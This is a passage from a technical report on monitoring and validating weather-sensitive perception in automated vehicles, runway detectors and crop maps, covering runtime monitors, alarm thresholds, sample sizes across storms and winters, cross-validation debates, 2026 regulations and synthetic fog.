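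Separately trained models can disagree more than repeated, randomized passes through one model, so comparing them is a stronger test for conditions the system cannot handle. But models trained on the same summer images may all make the same mistake in January. Running several full models also multiplies the computing time, which is a much bigger problem in a moving car than in making a map.

### Distance from the training data

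A monitor can also check an image before the model processes it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for a runway detector. It measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images, such as in the outermost 1%. If each of the four measurements rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they reject up to 4%, so the system loses some usable images even in good weather.

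Checking measurements one at a time misses odd combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how measurements vary together. For two of them it is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

where x and y are distances from the average in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. Suppose that bright training images usually have high contrast too (ρ = 0.8). A daytime fog image is one standard deviation brighter than average and one lower in contrast. Neither value is unusual alone, but D² is 10, and only about 1 in 150 ordinary images would lie that far out. An image one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of just 1.1.

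Dario and colleagues also checked whether each approach lay within the operating domain, which they had limited to clear daylight. But their image collection has no weather data, so the check covered only the aircraft's position and attitude, and an approach through fog would have passed the check.

A model does not always get unfamiliar images wrong. YOLO11m was trained without snowy images, yet its average precision for cars was 0.84 in snow and 0.83 in clear weather. A monitor that rejected every snowy image would not have improved car detection, although average precision for people fell by 10% in snow. Models also make mistakes on familiar images. Dario and colleagues therefore judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it stops, the wrong outputs it lets through and the right outputs it blocks.

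A neural network trained to recognize familiar images can detect subtler changes than a brightness check can, but it is a second trained model that can also fail. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes such detectors because each would need its own training, safety assurance and operating domain.

### Sensor checks and disagreement between sensors

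A system can detect some sensor faults without a trained model. Mud on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves, so pixels that hardly change over a minute of driving are probably blocked.

A low count of lidar echoes is ambiguous. *AVD* (2026), which describes a remotely operated wheelchair, notes that most of a lidar's full circle faces open space, where no echo is the correct reading. Checking for echoes in the direction of travel is more useful. In 2,025 scans, some of them through mist, dust or a film over the sensor, the wheelchair's lidar never lost the forward view entirely.

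Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, combined 12 measurements from a ground robot, including the number, density and strength of lidar echoes and the gap between the lidar and radar position estimates. Using only smoke-free driving data, they trained a network to reproduce sequences of these measurements, so its error grows when a sequence is unusual. The robot switches to radar when the error exceeds 99% of the errors from training, or when no scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds.

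When a robot drove through a tunnel filled with artificial smoke, its lidar data worsened gradually on one route and stopped arriving on the other. The robot switched to radar both times, and it never switched needlessly in clean air. The test consisted of only four runs and had no independent record of the robot's true position. To suppress brief false alarms, the method averages the error over the last 50 scans, which takes ten seconds at five scans a second. A truck at 100 km/h covers 280 m in that time, though severe smoke would trigger the alarm sooner.

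Comparing sensors shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Mukherjee and colleagues trust the radar when sensors disagree, which is reasonable in smoke. The comparison fails when the weather affects every sensor alike, as on Air France Flight 447.

### Tests of multimodal models

A large multimodal model could in principle do all this checking itself, but on ObsDriveBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often misjudged what a sensor could observe. Yan and colleagues also trained their own model, ObsDrive, starting from a much smaller open model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

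| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ObsDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how well a sensor observes an object | 44 | 54 | 66 |
| Pick the sensor that observes it best | 19 | 28 | 47 |
| Judge whether the sensors agree | 59 | 82 | 81 |
| Choose the cautious action | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| Judge whether a planned path is safe | 54 | 72 | 99 |

GPT-5 picked the best sensor less often than random guessing would. The models' high scores for caution are weak evidence that they recognise poor visibility. If caution is nearly always the right answer, a model that always chose to slow down would score just as well, even though it would also slow the car in clear weather.

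After training on normal weather only, ObsDrive judged visibility correctly 65% of the time in normal weather, 38% in sleet and 37% in snow. After further training on bad weather, the figures rose to 68%, 67% and 63%. So a monitor can have the same seasonal gap as the model it is supposed to check. These scores probably overstate ObsDrive's accuracy, because its training and test questions come from the same dataset and labelling process.

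### Base rates, forecasts and the date

Forecasts, roadside visibility sensors and the calendar don't depend on the vehicle's own sensors, so fog on the lens doesn't affect them. But they are coarse, and a flood warning can cover a whole county where most streets stay dry. They are mainly useful for estimating how common bad conditions currently are, which determines how much to trust an alarm.

Suppose that a detector raises an alarm in 95% of bad conditions and, wrongly, in 2% of good ones. If bad conditions fill a share π of driving time, the share of alarms that are real is

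0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02 × (1 − π))

With π = 1%, only 32% of alarms are real. In a fog season with π = 15%, 89% are. The table also includes a hypothetical, more sensitive setting of the same detector, which catches 99% of bad conditions with a 6% false alarm rate. The times in the table are for 100 hours of driving.

| Period and setting | Bad conditions | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
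|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months, normal setting | 1 h | 3 min | 2.0 h | 32% |
| Ordinary months, sensitive setting | 1 h | 0.6 min | 5.9 h | 14% |
| Fog season, normal setting | 15 h | 45 min | 1.7 h | 89% |
| Fog season, sensitive setting | 15 h | 9 min | 5.1 h | 74% |

In ordinary months, the sensitive setting adds about four hours of false alarms and catches another 2.4 minutes of bad conditions. Drivers will soon ignore all the alarms if six in seven are false. In the fog season, the setting adds 3.4 hours of false alarms but catches another 36 minutes of bad conditions. Each extra minute caught therefore adds 99 minutes of false alarms in ordinary months and under 6 in the fog season.

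The alarm threshold should therefore change with the season. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a missed one. The system should raise the alarm when the sensor evidence is more than

(C_f / C_m) × (1 − π) / π

times as likely in bad conditions as in good ones. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the evidence must be 25 times as likely in ordinary months but only 1.4 times in the fog season.

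When a condition recurs predictably, its prior probability π can be estimated in advance. Climate records give a monthly figure, the sun's position gives the hours when glare is possible on each road, and a forecast replaces both when it is more specific. However, the threshold would be high for fog in a month that rarely has any, so the system could miss it. An operator can avoid this by letting the calendar lower the threshold but never raise it above a fixed value. For a crop map, the image dates alone may be enough to estimate π.

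### Handing over, slowing down and stopping

Handing control to the driver makes sense when conditions impair the sensors but not the person, such as glare on a camera behind the mirror. It makes less sense in thick fog, where the driver can't see either. It also fails if the driver doesn't expect it. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.

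Slowing down has few drawbacks, so a system can do it on weaker evidence than it needs for an alert or a stop. It is also the natural response for a vehicle with no driver. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, had to test them in dust storms before it opened its route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Its trucks slow down in dust and, if necessary, pull over or leave the highway, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* reports that the trucks' combined sensors have twice the range of cameras in dense dust. If cameras reached 50 m and the combined sensors 100 m, a truck that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² could safely drive at up to 57 km/h with cameras alone and 83 km/h with all its sensors.

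Stopping in a traffic lane is itself hazardous, especially in the conditions that make a system stop. If a robotaxi stops on a road in fog with 50 m visibility, a driver approaching from behind at 80 km/h will hit it at about 65 km/h. This assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s². A safe state therefore usually means a side street, a car park or at least the hard shoulder. The vehicle must still perceive well enough to get there, which is a reason to raise the alarm before its perception degrades too far.

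In a storm, a whole fleet may need to stop at once, so its operator needs enough places to park every vehicle. An aircraft that loses sight of the runway can climb away and try again or divert, if it has enough fuel. A map-maker has the easiest choice, which is to leave doubtful areas blank.

### Service limits and lost service

The safest time to stop is before the trip begins, and only a forecast gives that much notice. Waymo's second pause in San Francisco in November 2026 was based on a forecast, but the first came only after cars had got stuck.

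Under a simple rule from meteorology, an operator should pause when the probability of a flood exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of pausing and L is the cost of driving into the flood. If L is five times C, the threshold is 20%. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding on each of 20 days. Pausing every day costs 20C, while driving every day costs about 30C, because about six of the days bring a flood. Pausing is right, although about 14 of the 20 pauses will look unnecessary afterwards. A better forecast, or a pause that covers only low-lying districts, lowers the cost without adding risk.

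When a robotaxi service pauses for a storm, some riders stay home, but others drive or take a taxi through it. The pause makes the streets safer only if the robotaxi is more dangerous then than the car that replaces it. Comparing the two would require crash rates by type of weather. Robotaxis that block a flooded street also delay everyone else, so the case for pausing is stronger in floods than in light rain.

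Bad weather of all types constrained driverless trucking in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025, according to Aurora (2026), a rare published figure of this kind. "Constrained" may include slower driving and late departures as well as cancelled trips, so 40% is probably an upper limit on lost time. If the trucks stood still for all of that time, lifting every weather limit would raise their working hours by two thirds without adding trucks. A gain that large would give a company a strong incentive to declare its system ready for rain.

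Aurora announced in February 2026 that its trucks could drive without a person in rain, fog and heavy wind, after more than four million tests of the new software. TribLive reports that snow remains excluded. Aurora cites 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 with no collisions that it attributes to its system. But the trucks drove nearly all of those miles under the old weather limits, so the record is evidence that those limits worked and provides little evidence of how the trucks will perform in rain and fog.

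## How validation should sample seasons and weather

Validation estimates, before deployment, how often a system will fail in service. Aurora ran more than four million tests before its trucks drove without a person in rain. How well those tests predict failures in rain depends on how many of them involved rain, how heavy it was and how many separate storms it came from. The same questions apply to a crop map or a runway detector, and a developer can answer them before collecting any data.

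### Listing the regimes

A sampling plan starts with a list of the seasonal and weather conditions the system will face where it is deployed. Climate records show how often the conditions measured by weather stations occur. Developers can use a taxonomy, or standard list of categories, to identify conditions that stations may not record, such as glare.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the main taxonomy for road vehicles, has weather headings for air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall, and further headings for particles in the air and for illumination. It puts the road surface under scenery, so a validation plan drawn only from the weather headings would include falling snow but leave out the snow that lies on the road for days afterwards. The standard has no heading for season, so a developer must add changes such as leaf fall.

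An earlier draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), separates the operating domain from the target operational domain, which is the conditions the system will actually meet. For a system deployed in Denver, snow belongs to the target domain whether or not the company includes it in the operating domain. The draft does not cover test procedures or the monitoring of conditions, so a system can have a complete ISO description without evidence about any of the conditions in it.

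Lists also differ in how they treat conditions that nobody thought of. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, distinguish a restrictive operating domain, which includes only the conditions it names, from a permissive one, which includes everything except the conditions it excludes. If the developer forgot wildfire smoke, a restrictive definition puts smoke outside the domain and a permissive one puts it inside. The restrictive form is safer for weather, but it helps only if the system can detect that it has met a condition not on the list, which the aircraft at Roselawn could not do.

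Each regime then needs severity bands with numerical limits. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the operational design domain to farm machinery, argues that test coverage can be measured reliably only when the domain's boundaries are clear. American weather observers call rain light up to 2.5 mm an hour, moderate up to 7.6 mm and heavy above that. A single band for fog is too wide. By Koschmieder's law, an object 60 m away keeps 84% of its contrast when visibility is 1,000 m, 41% when it is 200 m and 3% when it is 50 m. Standing water needs its own bands, because the depth of a flood depends on drains and slopes as well as on the rain.

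The number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. Ten weather bands (clear air and three bands each of rain, snow and fog), three kinds of light and four road surfaces make 120 combinations. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 behaviours that an automated car needs and crosses them with the operating conditions to generate families of test scenarios. Crossing these behaviours with all 120 combinations would give 2,520 families.

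Many combinations of conditions never occur, such as heavy rain on a dry road. Others occur more often than multiplying the frequencies of their parts would predict. Suppose snow makes up 2% of a fleet's yearly miles and darkness 25%. Multiplying them gives 0.5% for snow at night. But snow falls in winter, when darkness might cover 40% of the miles, so the true figure would be 0.8%. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the University of Warwick's engineering group for the UN's vehicle rules, notes that dependencies exist between particular values as well as between attributes.

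If the budget doesn't allow for testing every combination, a developer can at least cover every pair of values. Forty well-chosen tests are enough to do this for the 120 combinations above. They will include heavy snow at night and ice at night, but not necessarily heavy snow on ice at night. A developer who knows that combination is dangerous should add a test for it.

### Weighting by exposure

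The developer estimates the error rate in each band and combines the rates with the formula for the overall error rate, using the exposure at the place of deployment rather than the mix of conditions in the test set. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year and Nashville, until then the coldest city in Waymo's service, under five. Denver's snowfall is more than eleven times Nashville's, but the weight for snow should not be scaled by that ratio, because exposure depends on how long snow stays on the road and follows snowfall only loosely. The Denver figure also depends on the record used, since the 30-year normal at the city's airport is 47 inches.

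A company that already operates in a place can measure exposure from its own logs if they are labelled by weather. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses AI models that accept images and text to describe driving scenes with part of the ISO taxonomy, without training them for the task. That could make labelling millions of clips affordable, but small labelling errors matter a lot for rare conditions. Suppose that snow makes up 2% of miles, and that the labelling model recognises 95% of it but also labels 1% of all other miles as snow. About a third of the miles labelled as snow would then have none. If the true error rate is 50 per 1,000 miles in snow and 1 elsewhere, the measured snow rate would be 33. Checking the labels against weather-station records would remove most of the false ones.

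Test miles need not follow exposure. The estimate of the overall rate is most precise when each regime's share of the test miles is proportional to

p_r × √λ_r

where p_r is the regime's exposure and λ_r its error rate. For the home city in the first section (2% snow, with 50 errors per 1,000 miles in snow and 1 elsewhere), snow should get about 13% of the test miles, more than six times its exposure. Over 100,000 test miles, this allocation is as precise as 157,000 miles in ordinary proportions. It also yields about 630 snow errors to study instead of 100.

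The published result should include the worst regime beside the average, which for this city means 50 beside 1.98.

### How many miles without a failure are enough

Missed detections are common enough to count. Serious failures may not happen at all during a test, and the developer then has to work out what zero failures prove. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is exp(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

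λ_max = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer than one failure per 100,000 snow miles, its cars must drive 300,000 snow miles without a failure. If snow makes up 2% of their driving, that takes 15 million miles in total. In 2025 Waymo had tens of thousands of snowy miles. If it had 50,000 and no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate in snow was six per 100,000 miles.

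The requirement grows with each failure during the test.

| Failures seen | Snow miles needed for a bound of 1 per 100,000 | Ordinary miles, at 2% snow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 15.0 million |
| 1 | 474,000 | 23.7 million |
| 2 | 630,000 | 31.5 million |
| 3 | 775,000 | 38.8 million |

If the target is one failure per 100,000 snow miles, a test that allows no failures will usually reject a system that only just meets it. Such a system has only a 5% chance of driving 300,000 snow miles without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must fail no more than about once per 2.8 million miles, 28 times less often than the target rate. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good system. The developer must set the test length and the number of allowed failures in advance, because anyone who keeps driving until the bound on the failure rate looks acceptable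 will pass some bad systems.

Deaths are so rare that test driving alone is an impractical way to show that a system meets a fatality target. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet the size of the one Waymo recalled, 3,791 cars, would need 11 months of driving day and night. If 2% of those hours were in snow, demonstrating the rate for snow alone would take the fleet 45 years. Developers therefore test for more common errors, such as detecting a pedestrian too late to stop, and must argue separately how often such errors lead to a death.

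### Counting storms instead of frames

The 3/n rule assumes independent miles, but a hundred cars in the same blizzard meet the same snow. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the total number of observations, such as labelled frames, and m is the number from each storm. The intra-cluster correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between storms. It is 0 if storms don't differ and 1 if every frame from a storm gives the same result.

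Suppose a developer labels 50,000 frames, 2,000 from each of 25 storms, and the correlation between frames from the same storm, ρ, is 0.1. The effective sample size is 50,000 / (1 + 1,999 × 0.1), or about 250 independent frames. If the detector misses 10% of pedestrians on these frames, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Treating all 50,000 frames as independent would give a margin of about 0.3 points.

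| Storms | Frames per storm | Total frames | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 229 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 249 |
| 25 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 249 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 496 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 982 |

The effective size can't exceed the number of storms divided by ρ, which is 250 here, however many frames the developer labels. Labelling 100 frames per storm reaches 92% of that limit. ACDC's annotators needed 3.3 hours per image, and at that rate 2,500 frames take about 8,000 hours and 50,000 take 165,000, so the money is better spent on reaching more storms. The Canadian driving dataset was recorded on three days, so its effective size at this ρ is at most about 30 frames, if a day counts as a storm.

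The formula's result depends heavily on ρ. In the example with 25 storms, the 50,000 frames would be equivalent to about 2,400 independent frames if ρ were 0.01, but only 83 if ρ were 0.3. A developer can estimate ρ by comparing error rates between storms, but the estimate is poor with few storms. If ρ is 0.1 and a detector's average miss rate is 10%, its miss rate varies between storms with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. That much variation seems plausible for snow, which can be dry powder one week and wet slush the next.

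For failures that occur only in a certain kind of storm, validation should use a simpler count, the number of storms. If 25 such storms pass without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 12% on the chance that the next such storm causes at least one. The bound is the same even if the fleet drove 300,000 miles in those storms and met its per-mile target. I would trust neither figure alone, but I would give the per-storm bound more weight because errors in a storm affect many vehicles on the same day.

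### Events that come once a decade

The most severe conditions may not occur during testing at all. An event with a return period of T years has a probability of 1/T in any one year, so a programme of y years misses it with probability

(1 − 1/T)^y

A two-year programme in one city misses a ten-year flood 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

| Return period | 2-year programme | 5-year programme | 10-year programme |
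|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 years | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 50 years | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 100 years | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A developer would have to test in one city for 29 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a ten-year flood there. Testing in many cities is faster. If the weather in Waymo's 14 cities were independent, two years in all of them would give 28 city-years of testing and a 5% chance of missing a ten-year flood. But one storm system can flood several Texas cities at once. If the 14 cities behave like seven independent ones, the chance of missing a ten-year flood in those two years is 23%. A flood in Houston is also an imperfect guide to one in Denver, and one flood is a single independent observation.

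The same arithmetic shows why developers can't ignore rare events. A service that runs for ten years in one city has a 65% chance of meeting a ten-year flood, and a service that runs for ten years in 14 cities should expect about 14 such floods. A developer who has not seen one can stage it, or can exclude such floods from the operating domain if the system or a forecast gives warning in time.

### Holding out storms, winters and years

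Independent storms improve validation only if the developer keeps them out of training. A random split can put near-identical frames in both the training and test sets, which may have happened when Gohari and colleagues tested their fine-tuned YOLOv8. What the test measures depends on the unit the developer holds out, such as a single frame or a whole storm.

| Held out | What the score estimates |
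|---|---|
| Random frames | Performance on more frames from the same storms |
| Whole storms | Performance in a new storm of a winter already sampled |
| Whole winters | Performance next winter in the same city |
| Whole cities | Performance in a city the system has not entered |

Estimating how well a system will perform next winter requires data from at least one complete winter that was not used in development, including model selection and threshold setting. For maps, Sialelli and colleagues tell developers to keep validation regions out of both training and model selection. They also describe a leak that occurs because Sentinel-2 image tiles overlap at their edges, so the same fields may appear in both training and test data even when developers assign each tile to only one.

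A developer with data from several periods can train a model on each one and test it on all the others. Fernández-Narro and colleagues' software for health records does this and shows the scores as a grid. A similar grid by month for the Warsaw building maps showed that the December model worked in almost no other month. A grid by winter would show whether a model trained in a mild winter works in a hard one.

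Holding out data makes the trained model worse. If a fleet operator has three winters of data and holds one out, the tested model trains on two winters, while the shipped model can train on all three. The held-out score therefore somewhat underestimates the shipped model's performance. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters.

### The dispute over blocked cross-validation

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Ordinary cross-validation assigns observations to parts at random, whereas in blocked cross-validation each part is a whole region, period or other cluster.

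In 2017 David Roberts and colleagues argued in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* that splitting data at random underestimates the error when neighbouring observations resemble each other. They recommended splitting such data into blocks, but warned that this can remove whole ranges of conditions from training, which forces the model to extrapolate and makes the error look too large.

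In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Pierre Ploton and colleagues mapped the biomass of central African forests from satellite and environmental data. Under random cross-validation, their model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in biomass, but when they held out whole areas, it explained almost none.

Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argued that a map's accuracy is an average over all its pixels and should be estimated by checking a random sample of them. The estimate is unbiased even when neighbouring pixels resemble each other, because the pixels are chosen at random. In their experiment with a biomass map, ordinary cross-validation came closer to the true accuracy than blocked cross-validation. Both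 did badly when the data were strongly clustered, but ordinary cross-validation did less badly.

Random cross-validation can overestimate a map's accuracy, and cross-validation with large blocks can underestimate it. Suppose a map is 90% accurate in the 80% of a region that resembles the places where the data come from, and 60% accurate in the remote 20%. Its true accuracy is 84%. Random cross-validation gives 90% because it only tests places like the sampled ones. Cross-validation with large blocks gives 60% because it treats every place as remote. Testing on a random sample of the whole region gives 84%.

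Wadoux and colleagues have the better argument, for random sampling, when a map covers a past year, because people can visit randomly chosen fields or check them on detailed images. According to Sialelli and colleagues, the global crop-mapping system WorldCereal validates its cropland layer with such a sample, while a canopy-height map they compare it with relies on its own test set. Random sampling also works for estimating how a fleet performed last winter, because the operator can draw random hours from its logs.

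Developers cannot randomly sample a season that has not happened, so they have to hold out past seasons to forecast performance in it, and here Roberts and colleagues have the better argument. The size of the held-out block should match the gap between the training data and the conditions the system will face. Holding out one winter is right for a fleet that will add each winter's data to its training, but holding out a city as well would be needlessly harsh if the fleet will stay in the same cities.

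The objection from Wadoux and colleagues still matters when some winters have much more snow than others. If one of three winters brought 90% of the snow, holding out that winter leaves almost no snow in the training data, and the model's score will be much worse than the deployed model's. A developer should publish the score for each held-out winter with the amount of snow left in the training data, so that readers can see whether the model failed because the winter was new or because the model had too little snow to learn from.

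### When the climate changes

Every exposure figure and return period comes from past weather. If the number of snow days a year has fallen steadily from 40 to 30 over three decades, the 30-year average is 35, which is 17% too high for today. Using only the last five years removes most of the bias, but an average over five winters is noisy.

Validation gets harder as snow becomes rarer. If snow falls from 2% to 1% of driving, a fleet needs 30 million ordinary miles instead of 15 million to collect its 300,000 snow miles. Each blizzard is still as dangerous as before, and the data from earlier ones are older. Heavy rain is increasing in many places, since air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. If a ten-year flood becomes a five-year flood, the chance that a vehicle meets one in ten years of service rises from 65% to 89%.

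Spring growth and harvest dates also shift, so an old crop calendar is a poor guide to when images should be taken. A developer can check for such trends by always holding out the most recent year. If the held-out year comes from the middle of the record, the model learns from the years on both sides, which it can't do once deployed. One held-out year isn't enough to distinguish a trend from an unusual year, so it is sensible to compute the overall error rate for a range of exposures. In the home city, raising the snow exposure from 2% to 4% would increase the overall rate by half, to 2.96 errors per 1,000 miles.

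### The average or the worst regime

A developer choosing between two models has to decide which measure to compare them by. Suppose model A makes 1 error per 1,000 miles outside snow and 50 in snow, while model B makes 1.6 outside snow and 25 in snow.

| Snow exposure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.49 | 1.83 |
| 2% | 1.98 | 2.07 |
| 3% | 2.47 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 10.80 | 6.28 |

System A has the better exposure-weighted average when snow makes up 2% of exposure, and system B does when it makes up 3%. They tie at 2.3%, and snow's share can easily vary by more than one percentage point from one winter to the next. If the systems are compared on their worst regime instead, B performs better regardless of exposure.

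One argument for using the average is that it counts every error equally. If all errors do the same harm, choosing B in a city with 2% snow means accepting about 5% more harm over the year. Some blizzards also cause every system to fail, so a worst-regime criterion that included them would approve none. The worst-regime criterion is also sensitive to noise. If a developer tests 40 regimes and each has a 5% chance of looking unacceptable by bad luck, at least one will do so 87% of the time.

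One reason to judge a system by its worst weather regime is that its exposure to each regime is uncertain and changes when the service moves. The overall error rate is an average across regimes, so it can't exceed the worst regime's rate under any mix of weather. Errors in a rare regime also happen close together, when ambulances and support staff are already busy, so they probably do more harm than the same number spread over a year.

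I think a system should first have to meet a minimum standard in every regime of its operating domain, and regimes where it can't should be removed from the domain. Among systems that pass, the average across regimes is a reasonable way to choose. The EU regulation has this structure. It requires the manufacturer to show that its system will not raise risk above that of manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Comparing with human drivers in the same scenario also keeps the standard from being absurdly high in a blizzard, since people drive badly in one too. However, human crash rates by type of weather are hard to find.

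### What the rules required in 2026

The EU regulation is the most specific. It requires the system to recognise the limits of its operating domain, including rain, snow, fog, light and time of day, and to bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches one. The approval authority must test the system under different environmental conditions within the domain. For conditions in the domain that the tests don't cover, the manufacturer must convince the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. The test cases must provide "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences".

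The regulation doesn't define "sufficient". The lane-keeping test has to last at least five minutes, which can show that a function works but is too short to measure a rate of one failure in 100,000 miles. The regulation also classes heavy rain and low sun in the cameras as "critical scenarios", the category that contains edge cases of exceptionally low probability, although low sun occurs at predictable times.

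One requirement in the regulation seems to assume dry roads. When another vehicle cuts in at a closing speed of 50 km/h, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if at least 1.41 seconds remain before impact, "independently of environmental conditions". This threshold is based on braking at 6 m/s². On packed snow a car may manage only 3 m/s², which raises the threshold to 2.56 seconds. A manufacturer that wants to include snow in its operating domain would have to document a departure from the standard parameters, which the regulation allows.

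*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, a March 2026 amendment, made unlimited production possible for vehicles with automated valet parking, which had been capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. It left the weather clauses unchanged. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written guidance on the regulation, with an appendix on generating scenarios and measuring their coverage.

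The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared validation method. The method centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft rules set no single performance threshold. The drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

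Countries must still write the global regulation into their own law. Canada held a consultation in spring 2026 that asked, among other things, whether Canadian driving conditions present risks that the framework misses, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The question is reasonable because a safety case that is complete for Phoenix can contain almost no evidence about driving through Winnipeg's long winters.

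In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal standard sets a weather test for automated driving. NHTSA asks for evidence after something has gone wrong. In a July 2026 letter, it asked Tesla how severe the conditions were for each detection distance, such as visibility or fog density. This amounts to a request for results by severity band, three years or more after the cars went on sale. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and the agency notes that wipers and headlights may overcome general rain and darkness. The request therefore largely excludes ordinary darkness, which caused the largest performance drop in the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested.

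Two voluntary standards cover part of the method. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is inadequate for real conditions, as when fog hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to leave fewer dangerous scenarios undiscovered. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address.

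| Rule or standard | Status | What it asks about weather |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Binding for approval in the EU | Tests in different conditions within the operating domain, and an argument for untested ones |
| UN rules | Take effect through each country's law | A safety case for the operating domain |
| US federal rules | Binding, but mostly applied after failures | No weather test before sale |
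| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | A search for conditions that trigger failures |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety case that covers the operating domain |

None of the five specifies a number of miles, storms or winters, with good reason. The right number depends on the regime, its exposure and the harm a failure would do, and a fixed mileage would encourage companies to collect the easiest miles. But 50,000 frames can look like strong evidence to an assessor who doesn't know how many storms they came from. The EU's application form already has an entry for the "uncertainty of the results", where authorities could require manufacturers to list the number of separate storms and winters behind the evidence for each regime.

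## Simulated and staged weather as a substitute

Waymo planned to test in Denver's snow during the winter of 2025–26, but the city had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, Metzger reported in *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* Developers can depend less on local weather by adding fog, rain or snow to recordings made in clear weather, simulating whole scenes, staging bad weather in a chamber or on a test track, or travelling to snowy places.

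### Fog added to clear recordings

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) presents Clear2Fog, a program that adds fog to camera images and lidar scans together. A neural network first estimates the distance to every pixel of a clear image, including the sky and far buildings that lidar can't reach. The user picks a visibility, and the program converts it into the attenuation coefficient β. The program estimates the brightness of the fog from the most distant parts of the image, within limits derived from more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. It then uses Koschmieder's law to mix that brightness into each pixel according to its distance. It uses the same β to weaken the lidar echoes and add false ones near the car.

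Earlier fog simulators often left the far distance clear or tinted the fog blue or green. In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people preferred Clear2Fog's images to an established simulator's 93% of the time.

Adding simulated fog to a clear recording mainly saves labelling time, because the boxes drawn on the clear recording still fit the foggy version. Each real bad-weather image in ACDC took 3.3 hours to label.

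Errors in the estimated distances cause errors in the simulated fog. If the network places a car at 72 m instead of 60 m, fog with β = 0.03 per metre leaves the car with 12% of its contrast instead of 17%.

Synthetic fog can also be too easy for a detector, because it weakens the camera's noise along with the scene. The coat and wall that differ by 100 brightness steps in clear air differ by 17 in fog. If the camera's noise is 2 steps, real fog leaves it at about 2, so the difference is 8 or 9 times the noise. Synthetic fog multiplies both the difference and the noise by 0.17, so the difference stays about 50 times the noise, or about 40 after the program rounds the image to whole steps. A detector can then recover detail that would have been lost in a real foggy image. Developers can correct this by adding noise back.

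The formula changes only the air in a clear-day recording. The road stays dry, no droplets settle on the lens, and oncoming drivers have not switched on their fog lights. Mohamed and Huang note that real fog usually keeps vehicles and pedestrians off the streets, while a converted recording keeps the traffic of a clear day, including its speeds and the gaps between vehicles.

### Gains in synthetic fog and in real fog

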